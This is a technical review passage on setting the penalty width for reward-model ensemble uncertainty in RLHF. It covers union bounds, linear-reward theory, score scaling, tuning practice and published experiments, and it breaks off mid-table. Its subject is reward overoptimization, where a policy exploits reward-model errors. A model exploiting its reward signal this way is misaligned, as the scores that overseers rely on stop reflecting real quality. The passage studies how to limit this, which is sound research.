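A 95% bound has a 95% chance of holding for a response chosen before scoring, but not for one that best-of-n sampling selects by its score. If 100 candidates have independent normal errors and the width is 1.645 standard deviations, about five bounds will be too high on average, and the chance that all 100 hold is only 0.6%. When the candidates are equally good and equally uncertain, best-of-n sampling picks the one with the largest overestimate, so the bound on the selected response fails 99.4% of the time.

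The guarantee for pessimism in offline learning requires margins that hold for all relevant responses at once. The simplest way to get them is a union bound, which limits the chance of at least one failure to the sum of the separate chances. For n candidates and 95% overall coverage, each bound may fail with probability 0.05/n, so the width k must satisfy 1 − Φ(k) = 0.05/n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

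| Candidates | Width for 95% overall coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 |
| 12,500 | 4.47 |

The n in the last row matches the largest search by Coste and colleagues. The width grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, and the union bound is nearly tight when errors are independent. If the errors of different responses are positively correlated, a smaller width is enough. In the extreme case where every response has the same error in units of its own σ, a width of 1.64 is enough for any n. So the right width depends on a second unknown correlation, between responses rather than between reward models.

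These figures assume that σ is known and the tails are normal. If you estimate σ from five ensemble members and treat the true reward as one more draw, the t distribution applies, and the width rises from 3.3 to 9.4 for 100 candidates and from 4.5 to about 32 for 12,500.

Such widths would make the scores nearly useless. At k = 4.5, a response whose mean is one unit higher than another's loses if its standard deviation is more than 0.22 larger, so the rule would mostly choose responses whose scores the models agree on. A high average reward also doesn't require the bound to hold for every candidate, since many bounds can fail on responses that are never selected. A developer who cares about the average therefore has good reason to use a smaller width, but the coverage calculation then no longer determines the width.

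PPO has no natural n, because the policy can shift probability towards any text. Coste and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens. With that limit and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a union bound over all possible responses needs a width of about 74. A useful guarantee for so many responses has to assume that their errors are related.

### The bound for linear rewards

Theoretical work usually assumes that the reward is linear in known features. The errors in a few weights then determine the errors for all responses, so there is no need to count candidates. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) derive a bound under this assumption in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They write the true reward as θ* · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt and response, and θ* is an unknown list of weights. For a language model,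 φ could be the output of a pretrained network with its last layer removed.

Let θ̂ be the weights that best fit N comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Let Σ be the average over the comparisons of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between θ̂ and θ* is at most

R = C · √[(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²N) + αB²].

The distance here is √[(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ(Σ + αI)(θ̂ − θ*)], where I is the identity matrix. It gives more weight to errors in directions that the comparisons cover well. (The paper writes n for N and λ for α.)

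The limit on the weights becomes a lower bound on the reward of every response, relative to a reference vector v:

θ̂ · (φ − v) − R · √[(φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + αI)⁻¹(φ − v)].

The radius R corresponds to the width k, and the square root corresponds to σ. The square root is small for responses that resemble the compared ones and large for those that don't. Computing R requires these quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Available for a language model? |
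|---|---|---|
| N | number of comparisons | yes |
| d | number of features | only if the network below the last layer stays fixed |
| δ | accepted probability of failure | the developer chooses it |
| α | small constant that keeps the matrix invertible | the developer chooses it |
| L | greatest length of any feature vector | measurable on samples, but not over all responses |
| B | limit on the length of θ* | no |
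| γ | 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)) | no, because it depends on B |
| C | constant from the proof | no value stated |

The radius is very sensitive to B because γ depends on B exponentially. The product LB is a limit on the size of any true reward, and γ is the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of that size. Where the curve is flat, choices between responses carry little information about the exact gap. The value of 1/γ is about 5 when LB is 1 and about 150 when LB is 5, so two developers with the same data who chose these two limits would compute radii that differ by a factor of about 30.

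Even favourable values give a bound too loose to use. With 4,096 features (a common size for a model with 7 billion parameters), 100,000 comparisons, δ = 0.05, LB = 1, C = 1 and a negligible α, the radius is 1.03. The square of the uncertainty term, averaged over the compared pairs, equals the number of features, d, so the term is typically about 64. Multiplying it by the radius gives a margin of about 66 on the difference in reward between two compared responses, although no true difference can exceed 2. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about 430 million comparisons.

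Zhu, Jordan and Jiao expect the features of meaningful prompts and responses to lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. If 50 dimensions were enough, the same calculation would give a margin of 0.83, which is informative but still wide. Someone would then also have to estimate the effective number of dimensions.

The assumption that reward is linear in fixed features is doubtful for most reward models. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao keep the features fixed in their analysis but note that InstructGPT's developers could also train them. They add that their own algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still assumes a fixed encoder with a linear reward and calls the resulting inequality a standard tool of RLHF theory.

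Zhang, Ton and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks by assuming an infinitely wide network. They bound the error of a predicted reward by b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e) plus a constant, where e is the response's last-layer embedding and M adds up the embeddings in the preference data. The factor b depends on the data and on δ, but the theorem doesn't specify its value. They then drop the constant, which is reasonable for comparing responses because it doesn't affect which is more uncertain. Without it, however, the interval no longer has its stated coverage. Someone choosing b also can't copy it from the radius R, because M is a sum over the dataset while Σ is an average, so the two uncertainty terms differ by a factor that grows with √N.

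### Units

Doubling the rewards halved λ* but left the switch point k* between responses A and B unchanged, because the variance coefficient λ has units and the width k does not. In general, a developer who multiplies every score by a constant a must divide λ by a to keep the same ranking.

A λ copied from one reward model can be too large for another whose scores are on a larger scale. Suppose one response leads another by 0.5, and the ensemble's scores for the leading response have a standard deviation of 0.5, while its members agree exactly on the other response. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty is 0.125, a quarter of the lead. If a second reward model ranks responses the same way and has the same relative uncertainty, but its scores are four times as large, the lead and the penalty are both 2, so the lead disappears.

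The scale of the reward scores depends on the labels and the training, even though the Bradley–Terry model in principle fixes the unit. Under that model, a gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning. When a gold model labels every pair without noise, the better response always wins, so the training loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart. When an experimenter flips 25% of the labels, the better response wins only 75% of the time, so the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1.

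Ensemble disagreement does not shrink along with the reward gaps. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the ensemble's variance started much higher with 25% of the labels flipped than with clean labels. It then grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the ensemble mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The same coefficient therefore subtracts different amounts from the reward on different datasets and at different stages of one training run. This is also true of k, which has no units but whose effect still depends on the ratio of disagreement to reward gaps.

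The invariance of k also requires all members to share the same scale. Suppose five reward models multiply the same underlying reward by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. They rank all responses identically, but their standard deviation is 14% of the size of the underlying reward, so a response with a reward of 3 receives three times the penalty of a response with a reward of 1.

### The arbitrary constant for each prompt

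Because Bradley–Terry training leaves the zero point open for each prompt, a member's score can be split as

r_i(x, y) = q_i(x, y) + C_i(x),

where q_i holds the information about preferences and C_i(x) is the arbitrary constant. The variance across members is

Var(q_i) + Var(C_i) + 2 · Cov(q_i, C_i).

Only the first term measures disagreement about the response. A variance penalty subtracts the same λ · Var(C_i) from the score of every response to a prompt, so this term doesn't change their ranking. But the covariance can differ between responses and favour one of them by accident.

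The constants distort the lower confidence bound even without any covariance, because the bound uses the square root of the variance. Suppose the members disagree about two responses with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. With k = 1, the bound penalizes the first response by 0.4 more. If the constants add an unrelated standard deviation of 1, the total standard deviations become 1.12 and 1.00, and the difference in the penalty falls to 0.11. The width would have to be about 3.5 times as large to restore the original difference. A width tuned on uncentred scores therefore partly corrects for arbitrary offsets and will be wrong for an ensemble with different ones.

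*RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that practitioners often overlook, and its training loss includes the same centring term that Eisenstein and colleagues used. But its search over settings set the term's weight to zero for several base models. The term also acts only on training pairs, so it does not guarantee centred scores for new prompts.

Subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt cancels C_i(x) exactly. The standard deviation then measures disagreement about how much better a response is than the reference, so the ranking can depend on which reference is used. If the reference is B from the earlier example, A has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.50, while both are zero for B. The bound therefore ranks B above A at any width above 0.60. If the reference is A, B has a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.50, while both are zero for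 A, so A ranks higher at every width. Subtracting each member's average score for the two responses gives both the same standard deviation, and the bound again always agrees with the mean.

The linear theory has the same problem. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same in both, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. Without a reference vector, the uncertainty about the first response grows without limit as α approaches zero, but using the second response's features as the reference keeps the uncertainty term at or below 1. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference, so that the comparisons cover more of the differences from it.

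## How do researchers set the width in practice?

Theory doesn't determine the width, so researchers choose it by experiment. They train several policies with different widths, score the results with a judge they trust more than the ensemble, and keep the best. In published experiments the judge is usually a gold reward model, which a project with real human preferences doesn't have.

### Searching over a grid

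A search over widths also has to cover the KL coefficient β, because both penalties constrain the policy and the best value of one depends on the other. Coste and colleagues chose the β that gave each rule its best final performance. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, PPO did best with β = 0.1 for the ensemble mean but β = 0.01 for the variance penalty and the worst-case rule, so comparing the rules at a single β would have favoured some over others.

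A modest grid might have five widths (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2), four KL coefficients and three random seeds, which makes 60 training runs. Tuning the ensemble mean alone (width 0) takes 12. Each run must train a policy from the start because the penalty affects which responses the policy learns to write. Researchers must repeat the search for each new ensemble because the spread of its scores will differ.

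Best-of-n sampling takes much less computation to tune. Coste and colleagues generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the proxies and the gold model, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 chips. Testing another coefficient then only requires recombining the proxy scores and looking up the gold score of the response that now ranks highest.

The search can also bias the comparison between rules. Suppose all the settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with standard deviation s. The best of the mean's 4 settings will look 1.03s better than it is, and the best of the bound's 16 settings (those with k above zero) will look 1.77s better. The bound will then appear to beat the mean by 0.74s, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Rerunning the two winning settings with new seeds and prompts removes the bias but takes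 six more runs. Coste and colleagues picked λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it performed best, then compared the rules using the same gold model. The resulting bias is probably small because each score averages over 1,000 prompts.

### Published settings

The table gives the settings from several studies in common notation.

| Work | Ensemble and use | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | five reward models, best-of-n and reinforcement learning | k = 1, fixed |
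| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | three members sharing one network | k = 1 |
| *RewardUQ* | 20 small scoring networks on one shared model | k = 2 |
| Coste and colleagues | five reward models, best-of-n | λ = 0.5 |
| Coste and colleagues | five reward models, PPO | λ = 0.1 for the variance plot, 0.5 for the win rates |
| Zhai and colleagues | five adapters, reinforcement learning | penalty on the standard deviation, no value of k stated |

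For PPO, Coste and colleagues give λ = 0.1 in their plot of ensemble variance during training, but in the same paper they label the win rates of their final policies λ = 0.5. Someone copying their PPO setting could therefore be off by a factor of five.

Comparing these variance coefficients with the widths requires knowing σ, because λ corresponds to k = λ(σ_A + σ_B) for a given pair of responses. If both standard deviations are near 0.5, λ = 0.5 is equivalent to a width of about 0.5, and λ = 0.1 to about 0.1. If both are near 2, the equivalent widths are about 2 and 0.4. There is therefore no consensus value in the published numbers, even though several look close together.

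### UP-RLHF

Zhai and colleagues explain the penalty in much more detail than they explain its size. Their method, uncertainty-penalized RLHF (UP-RLHF), starts from an objective that penalizes the policy for departing from the process that produced the training data. The probabilities under that process are unknown, so they substitute those of the starting model, which gives the usual KL penalty. They argue that this substitute only weakly discourages bad responses. If the policy gives a sampled response a lower probability than the starting model did, the log ratio is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

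They therefore add ensemble disagreement as another sign that a response is unlike the data. The new objective has two coefficients, β and k, instead of one. The derivation doesn't fix the ratio between them, so they still have to choose k.

#### Making the adapters disagree

To save memory, all the reward models share one pretrained network and differ only in their adapters. An adapter leaves a large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. The matrix A reduces the layer's input to a few numbers, and B expands them to the size of the layer's output. Together, the adapters have 4.53% as many parameters as a 350-million-parameter reward model and 1.25% as many as a 7-billion-parameter one.

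Adapters with different random starting weights still agreed too much to give a useful σ. Zhai and colleagues therefore stack the A matrices of all the members into one tall matrix and add a term to the training objective that favours a high value of

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in independent directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and dividing by it ensures that scaling up the adapters does not raise the ratio. For example, five adapters that each reduce the input to 8 numbers, with equal strength in every direction, have a ratio of √8 (about 2.8) if they are identical and √40 (about 6.3) if they use 40 perpendicular directions. The term therefore pushes the members to use different features of the input.

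The rest of the objective fits the ensemble's mean score to the human comparisons, without fitting each member separately. If one member's score for a response rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, σ changes but the mean stays the same, so the fit does too. σ therefore depends partly on the weight of the diversity term, as it did in *RewardUQ*.

#### The penalty and the KL loss

During policy training, each response receives the reward

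μ − k(σ − σ̄),

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation over all the samples seen so far. A response with more disagreement than that average loses reward, and one with less gains some. The average lags behind when disagreement rises, so most new responses then face a net deduction.

Zhai and colleagues keep the KL term out of this reward so that the two penalties don't interfere with each other. They minimize a separate loss, β times the average squared log ratio between the policy and the starting model. Squaring prevents negative log ratios from acting as a bonus. When the policy is close to the starting model, the squared log ratio averages about twice the KL divergence, so a given β restrains the policy roughly twice as strongly as it would in the usual objective. This factor of two doesn't hold when the policy moves further away, and a pair of coefficients from UP-RLHF doesn't carry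 over to standard PPO.

#### Results

The experiments cover two tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, the policy has 1.3 billion parameters, the reward models 350 million, and the gold model 6 billion. The gold model also relabelled the preference data, so its scores are the exact target in this simulation. For helpful answers, the policy and the reward models have 7 billion parameters and learn from human labels. The judge for this second task has only 3 billion parameters, but Zhai and colleagues chose it because it had more training data.

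The diversity term made little difference to accuracy. On the helpfulness data, an ordinary adapter ensemble predicted 71.0% of the human choices and the diverse one 72.0%, compared with 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned reward model. On the summaries, both ensembles predicted 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for the single model.

The term had a clearer effect on σ. In the ordinary ensemble, σ rose quickly until the policy's KL divergence reached about 50, which made good responses hard to tell from those of overoptimized policies at higher KL. In the diverse ensemble, σ rose gradually over the whole range, so a penalty on it could still separate the two.

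The most useful test of the penalty removed it but kept the diverse ensemble. Over four seeds on the summarization task, the policy trained on the ensemble mean clearly overoptimized. With the penalty, the gold score no longer fell, although the ensemble's own score ended lower. UP-RLHF also beat ordinary RLHF on both tasks, but that comparison is less informative about the penalty because the baseline used a single fully fine-tuned reward model and so differed in several ways.

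Zhai and colleagues suggest that the lower ensemble score came from reduced exploration, since the penalty discourages unfamiliar responses whether they are good or bad. They concede that the method may be too conservative about high-quality responses close to the training data, and propose balancing the two penalties differently for different samples. A smaller k might also have avoided the problem, but they show no results for a range of widths.

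### A habit from offline reinforcement learning

Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both drew on offline reinforcement learning, where tuning a penalty coefficient was already routine. An influential example is MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), which trains an ensemble of models on recorded data to predict the results of actions, then trains a policy on those predictions. It lowers each predicted reward by a coefficient times an estimate of the models' error.

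The theory behind MOPO does prescribe a value. If rewards never exceed r_max in size and each further step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, the coefficient is

γ · r_max / (1 − γ).

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty coefficient from MOPO's proof is 99. But the proof requires an error estimate that is never too low, and MOPO's estimate, the largest noise level that any of its models predicts, doesn't guarantee that. Yu and colleagues therefore treat the coefficient as a setting to tune, larger if the estimate is too low and smaller if it is too high.

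One group of researchers tried penalty coefficients of 1 and 5, each with two lengths of simulated trajectory, on 12 standard datasets of simulated robot movement. With three seeds for each combination, that makes 144 runs. They chose a coefficient of 1 for eight datasets and 5 for two. For the remaining two, they used 0.5 and 2, which were outside the original grid.

The penalty mattered more when the policy had to move further from the recorded behaviour. On one standard dataset, the average return was 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. On a task that required a four-legged robot to run in a new direction, the average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it.

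*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) used a much wider automated search, which chose the type of uncertainty estimate, its coefficient, the number of models and the trajectory length for each of the same 12 datasets. The search took about 200 hours per dataset on one graphics card, or 2,400 hours in all, and raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. Because all four choices changed together, the gain can't be attributed to the coefficient alone.

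The chosen coefficients varied enormously:

| Uncertainty estimate | Datasets | Range of chosen coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 6 | 0.99 to 37.28 |
| Ensemble variance | 3 | 0.21 to 5.92 |
| Largest predicted noise (as in MOPO) | 3 | 4.56 to 39.08 |

Units explain part of this range. The estimates mostly measure uncertainty about a robot's next position and speed, so the coefficient has to convert that uncertainty into units of reward. In RLHF, k has no units, which gives some reason to expect a narrower range. Robotics researchers also still tune the coefficient by trial. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) compared several coefficients for a walking robot and found that the policy exploited model errors at 0.5 or below but not at 1.0.

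In these searches, the researchers picked coefficients by running the finished policies in the true simulator, which the offline setting is supposed to rule out. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call a single setting for all tasks the most realistic test. RLHF experiments that tune k with a gold model have the same problem.

### Judging policies without a gold model

A real project needs a substitute for the gold model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. These tests can catch a bad final policy, but choosing among dozens of policies requires many more measurements.

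#### Human labels

Fresh human comparisons are the most direct substitute, but they are expensive when policies differ only slightly. About 780 comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 55% win rate against a reference policy at the 5% significance level, so testing 20 settings takes about 15,600 labels. Detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 comparisons per setting. Careless labeling also shrinks the measured differences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a policy whose responses are better 60% of the time wins only 55% of the comparisons.

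With best-of-n, a developer can compare two widths using fewer labels by labeling only the prompts where the widths lead to different selected responses. This doesn't work with PPO, because each width produces a separate policy that generates its own responses.

Reusing preference data held back from reward-model training requires no new labels, but the existing labels are for old responses, so good performance on them may not predict what happens under strong optimization. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

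#### Another reward model

A second reward model, or a prompted language model, can easily score any number of new responses, but it works as a judge only to the extent that its errors differ from the ensemble's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that when the members of an ensemble share a bias, optimizing their average leads, as the ensemble grows, to the policy that is best for the biased reward. A judge with the same bias would score that policy highly, so its scores would not indicate that k should be larger. Training the judge from a different base model and on labels from different people reduces this risk, but doesn't show how much bias remains.

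#### Early stopping

A developer can also let training run and stop when quality starts to fall. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes regular checks with fresh human ratings as simple but expensive. *InfoRM* (2024) computes a warning sign automatically from the reward model's internal representation of the responses. This requires no new labels, but it may miss errors that the representation doesn't reflect.

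Early stopping limits overoptimization but does not correct the ranking of responses during training. It also makes the choice of k depend on the length of training, since a policy that stops early has less opportunity to find errors in the reward model, so a smaller penalty can be enough.

### Widths that change during training

Since the best k may change during training, several methods adjust a coefficient as they go.

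Lu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind for the ensemble standard deviation. At every training epoch it takes a step to reduce the average of

log k · (Λ − kσ),

where Λ is a target for the penalty. The adjustment comes to rest when the average penalty kσ equals Λ. Starting from k = 1, the coefficient usually settled within 50 epochs. With Λ = 1 and one trajectory length for all 12 datasets, the average score was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with settings tuned to each dataset. Taking the better of two setups for each dataset, one of them with Λ = 0.5, raised it to 57.8. So the result still depended on choices that someone had to make. Holding the average penalty constant also requires a smaller k when disagreement is larger, which is the wrong direction if the disagreement comes from a policy drifting into unreliable territory.

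#### Meeting a constraint

Moskovitz and colleagues adjust coefficients to meet explicit limits. They worked with GPT-2 on everyday dialogue and combined two rewards, one for overlap with a reference reply and one for matching its intent. Each reward was useful only up to a certain level, which they call its proxy point. Above that level, a separate evaluation score began to fall.

Their method gives each reward a multiplier that training updates along with the policy. In its basic form, the policy maximizes

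v₀ + Σ m_i(v_i − θ_i),

where v₀ measures closeness to the starting model, v_i is the average of reward i, θ_i is its proxy point and m_i is its multiplier. If reward i is below its proxy point, m_i rises and the policy works harder on it. If the reward overshoots, m_i falls, and in the version with the best final score it can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. That version and one other did better than PPO with fixed weights.

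Moskovitz and colleagues still had to find the proxy points. They used 10 training runs, regularly checking the evaluation score, and also tuned PPO's fixed weights over 10 runs. Raising or lowering the proxy points by 10% made the final policy worse. They also searched for the points during a single run of double length, which took less computing but still required the evaluation score. That score averaged automatic text measures, whereas people running a real project would want human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline with one reward model, and found its threshold with a gold model. Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *L3Ms Lagrange Large Language Models*, also treat alignment as training under constraints, with requirements that depend on the application.

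The multipliers in these experiments weight rewards and do not set k, but the same idea would work for the bound. A developer could maximize the ensemble mean while requiring the average standard deviation to stay at or below a limit s. The policy would then maximize the average of μ − k(σ − s), and after each batch k would change to

max(0, k + η · (average σ − s)),

where η is a small step size. With s = 0.5, η = 0.1 and an average σ of 0.7, k rises by 0.02. Zhai and colleagues' penalty has the same form, with the running average in place of s and a fixed k.

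This replaces the choice of k with a choice of s, which is easier to interpret but no easier to justify. Unlike a fixed k, an adjustable k can also grow until the penalty dominates the mean. This happens if arbitrary offsets between the reward models keep σ above s for every response, because then no policy can meet the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues keep their multipliers within fixed bounds for stability, and k would need a cap as well.

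#### When new labels arrive

The case for a positive k assumes that nobody will correct the reward models during training. Coste and colleagues point out that they collected all feedback in advance, and they leave open whether ensembles help as much when people keep labelling new responses.

When a developer can collect new labels, disagreement between reward models is useful because it shows where human judgments can improve the models most. The developer might therefore choose responses to label by μ + kσ, which reverses the sign of the penalty in the lower bound. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction for MOPO, noting that model errors can drive exploration and lead to corrections online but do harm when no new data will be collected. A project could use μ + kσ to choose which responses to show labellers and keep the lower bound for the policy it releases.

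The penalty may also shrink without anyone changing it. *MOORe* (2022) continued training online after an offline stage with MOPO's penalty. The average uncertainty term fell quickly as new data improved the models, so the penalty had little influence late in training.

### Caution in an earlier training stage

The width that works may also depend on how developers trained the starting policy. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a more cautious offline stage led to worse overoptimization later. They did not vary the width, though, because their later stage maximizes the ensemble mean, which keeps k at zero.

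They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO's coefficient β acts as a KL coefficient, so a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained three versions further on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They measured true quality by whether the answers were correct.

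To measure damage, they divided the reward score and the accuracy by their initial values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run.

| β in the offline stage | Damage | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with a p-value below 0.05, but three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The weight of the KL penalty in the later stage also rose with β, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage.

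Their explanation is that a higher β makes the policy's responses less varied, but the proof in their appendix shows the opposite, and the measured variety was almost the same for all three versions.

The damage measure may be unreliable. For the lowest β, the difference between the two ratios fell to about −3 million. This run probably began with a measured accuracy of zero, because dividing an accuracy of 36% by the tiny constant that the formula uses to avoid division by zero gives a number of that size. If so, its damage score would not be comparable with the others.

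Average disagreement among the reward models was 16% higher after the most cautious offline stage than after the least cautious one, so a bound with the same k would have subtracted 16% more on average. A developer who changes the offline stage therefore has reason to check the width again, even if the reward models stay the same.

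## Does the bound beat the mean, and how much does its width matter?

Choosing a width takes extra training runs, which are worthwhile only if the resulting policy is better than one trained on the ensemble mean. The published evidence is mixed. Penalizing disagreement among the reward models helped in experiments with small reward models, noisy labels and strong optimization. With larger reward models trained on human preferences, the bound and the mean gave similar results, and the mean was often slightly ahead. Neither rule removed errors that all the reward models made.

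### Small reward models and noisy labels

The best evidence for a penalty comes from Coste and colleagues. They compared the ensemble mean with the variance penalty and the worst-case rule, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and, in their main experiments, five 44-million-parameter reward models. They did not test the lower confidence bound itself.

With clean labels, best-of-n sampling did not overoptimize using the ensemble mean, the variance penalty or the worst-case rule, even with 12,500 candidates. With 25% of the labels flipped, the gold score eventually fell when sampling used the mean, but not when it used the variance penalty or the worst-case rule.

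The final scores differed less than this contrast suggests. All three rules raised the final gold score of best-of-n sampling over the average single reward model, by up to about 75% with flipped labels and up to about 30% with clean labels. These percentages depend on the zero point of the gold model's scale, which is arbitrary under Bradley–Terry training. Win rates don't, so the table shows how often the gold model scored each rule's responses higher than those obtained with a single reward model, with 25% of the labels flipped and λ = 0.5.

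| Reward model size | Optimization | Ensemble mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The variance penalty's win rate is 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points higher than the mean's in best-of-n sampling, and 7 to 8 points higher with PPO. The standard deviation of the win rates across the five single-model opponents is about 1 point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO. But both rules face the same opponents, so part of this variation cancels in the comparison.

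A penalty probably matters more under PPO because the policy changes in response to it. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among responses generated by the starting model, whereas PPO trains the policy to generate more of whatever scored well, including responses that one reward model overrates. The disagreement measurements fit this explanation. With clean labels, the ensemble's variance almost tripled when PPO optimized the mean, but rose only slightly under the variance penalty. The contrast was similar with flipped labels.

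Without a KL penalty, the variance penalty and the worst-case rule reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not prevent it, though their final gold scores were higher than those of the mean and of a single reward model. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, both rules prevented overoptimization with almost no loss in final score. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 for this, and its policy ended clearly worse. In runs of 10,000 PPO steps instead of 3,000, the ensemble policies stayed close to their best scores.

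Coste and colleagues also varied λ for ensembles of different sizes, with and without label noise. The final gold score changed little over most of the values they tried, and they concluded that there is "potentially no need to tune this hyperparameter". Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little.

These results support using some penalty in this setting, but they don't establish a value of λ that works elsewhere. All the sweeps used the same gold model and kind of ensemble, so the scale of disagreement stayed roughly constant. Coste and colleagues also chose λ and β by gold score.

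### No detectable difference with a larger network

Zhang and colleagues tested the lower confidence bound with their memory-saving ensembles of three reward models on a shared 7-billion-parameter network. They ran best-of-n sampling with 50, 100 and 200 candidates and 10 random seeds. They ran PPO with five seeds and a KL coefficient of 0.02, and evaluated the policy every 100 steps. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the responses beat those of a GPT-3 baseline.

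In tests of several widths, the lower confidence bound did not differ significantly from the ensemble mean, whether or not the ensemble members had separate adapters.

An experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. If the win rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, ten seeds per rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.5 points. With five seeds per rule, the difference would have to be about 3.5 points for the same chance of detection. Two of the three best-of-n differences in the table above are smaller than 2.5 points.

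The bound may also have made little difference because the ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly. With three members, σ is very noisy, and members that share most of their network have fewer ways to differ. The result is good evidence that a bound built on a small ensemble with a mostly shared network makes no large difference, but weaker evidence about ensembles with separate networks.

### Results with the width fixed at one

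Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They pretrained five networks at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each network five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They then built ensembles of five models that varied either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed, and compared the mean with the bound at k = 1.

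The next table shows how a reward model larger than any in the ensembles scored the selected responses. The ensembles chose each summary of a Reddit post from 64 candidates and each helpful answer from 32.

| Reward model size | Seed that varies | Summaries: mean | Summaries: bound | Helpfulness: mean | Helpfulness: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | fine-tuning | −0.220 | −0.186 | 0.635 | 0.615 |
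| 220 million | pretraining | −0.130 | −0.086 | 0.691 | 0.661 |
| 770 million | fine-tuning | 0.342 | 0.343 | 0.778 | 0.758 |
| 770 million | pretraining | 0.549 | 0.513 | 0.847 | 0.802 |
| 3 billion | fine-tuning | 0.695 | 0.644 | 0.884 | 0.837 |
| 3 billion | pretraining | 0.831 | 0.781 | 0.932 | 0.876 |

The bound scores higher than the mean in only three of the twelve comparisons, all on summaries, and one of these differences is 0.001. On summaries, the bound helps the smallest reward models and hurts the largest. On helpfulness, the mean scores higher at every size.

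All these differences are small. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.05 means the better response wins about 51% of the time. In win rate against the starting policy, the bound beats the mean by at most 1.0 percentage point and trails it by at most 1.9. Using an ensemble and varying its pretraining seed both mattered more. For summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, switching from the bound to the mean adds 0.050 to the score of a pretraining-seed ensemble. Varying the pretraining seed instead of the fine-tuning seed adds 0.136 under the mean, and replacing a single reward model with the pretraining-seed ensemble adds 0.246.

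The differences under reinforcement learning were sometimes much larger, but some favored the bound and others the mean. On helpfulness with the smallest reward models and β = 0.025, the bound raised the score from 0.041 to 0.240 when the ensemble members differed in fine-tuning seed, but lowered it from 1.220 to 0.636 when they differed in pretraining seed.

Both comparisons come from policies that had already overoptimized. Doubling β to 0.05 gave scores between 1.50 and 1.75 for both rules and both kinds of ensemble. For the fine-tuning-seed ensemble, doubling β improved the mean's score about seven times as much as switching to the bound did. The tables give no error bars, and scores in such an unstable region could change considerably in a repeat run.

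A fairer comparison tunes the KL coefficient, β, separately for each rule, as a developer would. The next table shows each rule's highest score across all the values of β in the experiment.

| Reward model size | Seed that varies | Summaries: mean | Summaries: bound | Helpfulness: mean | Helpfulness: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
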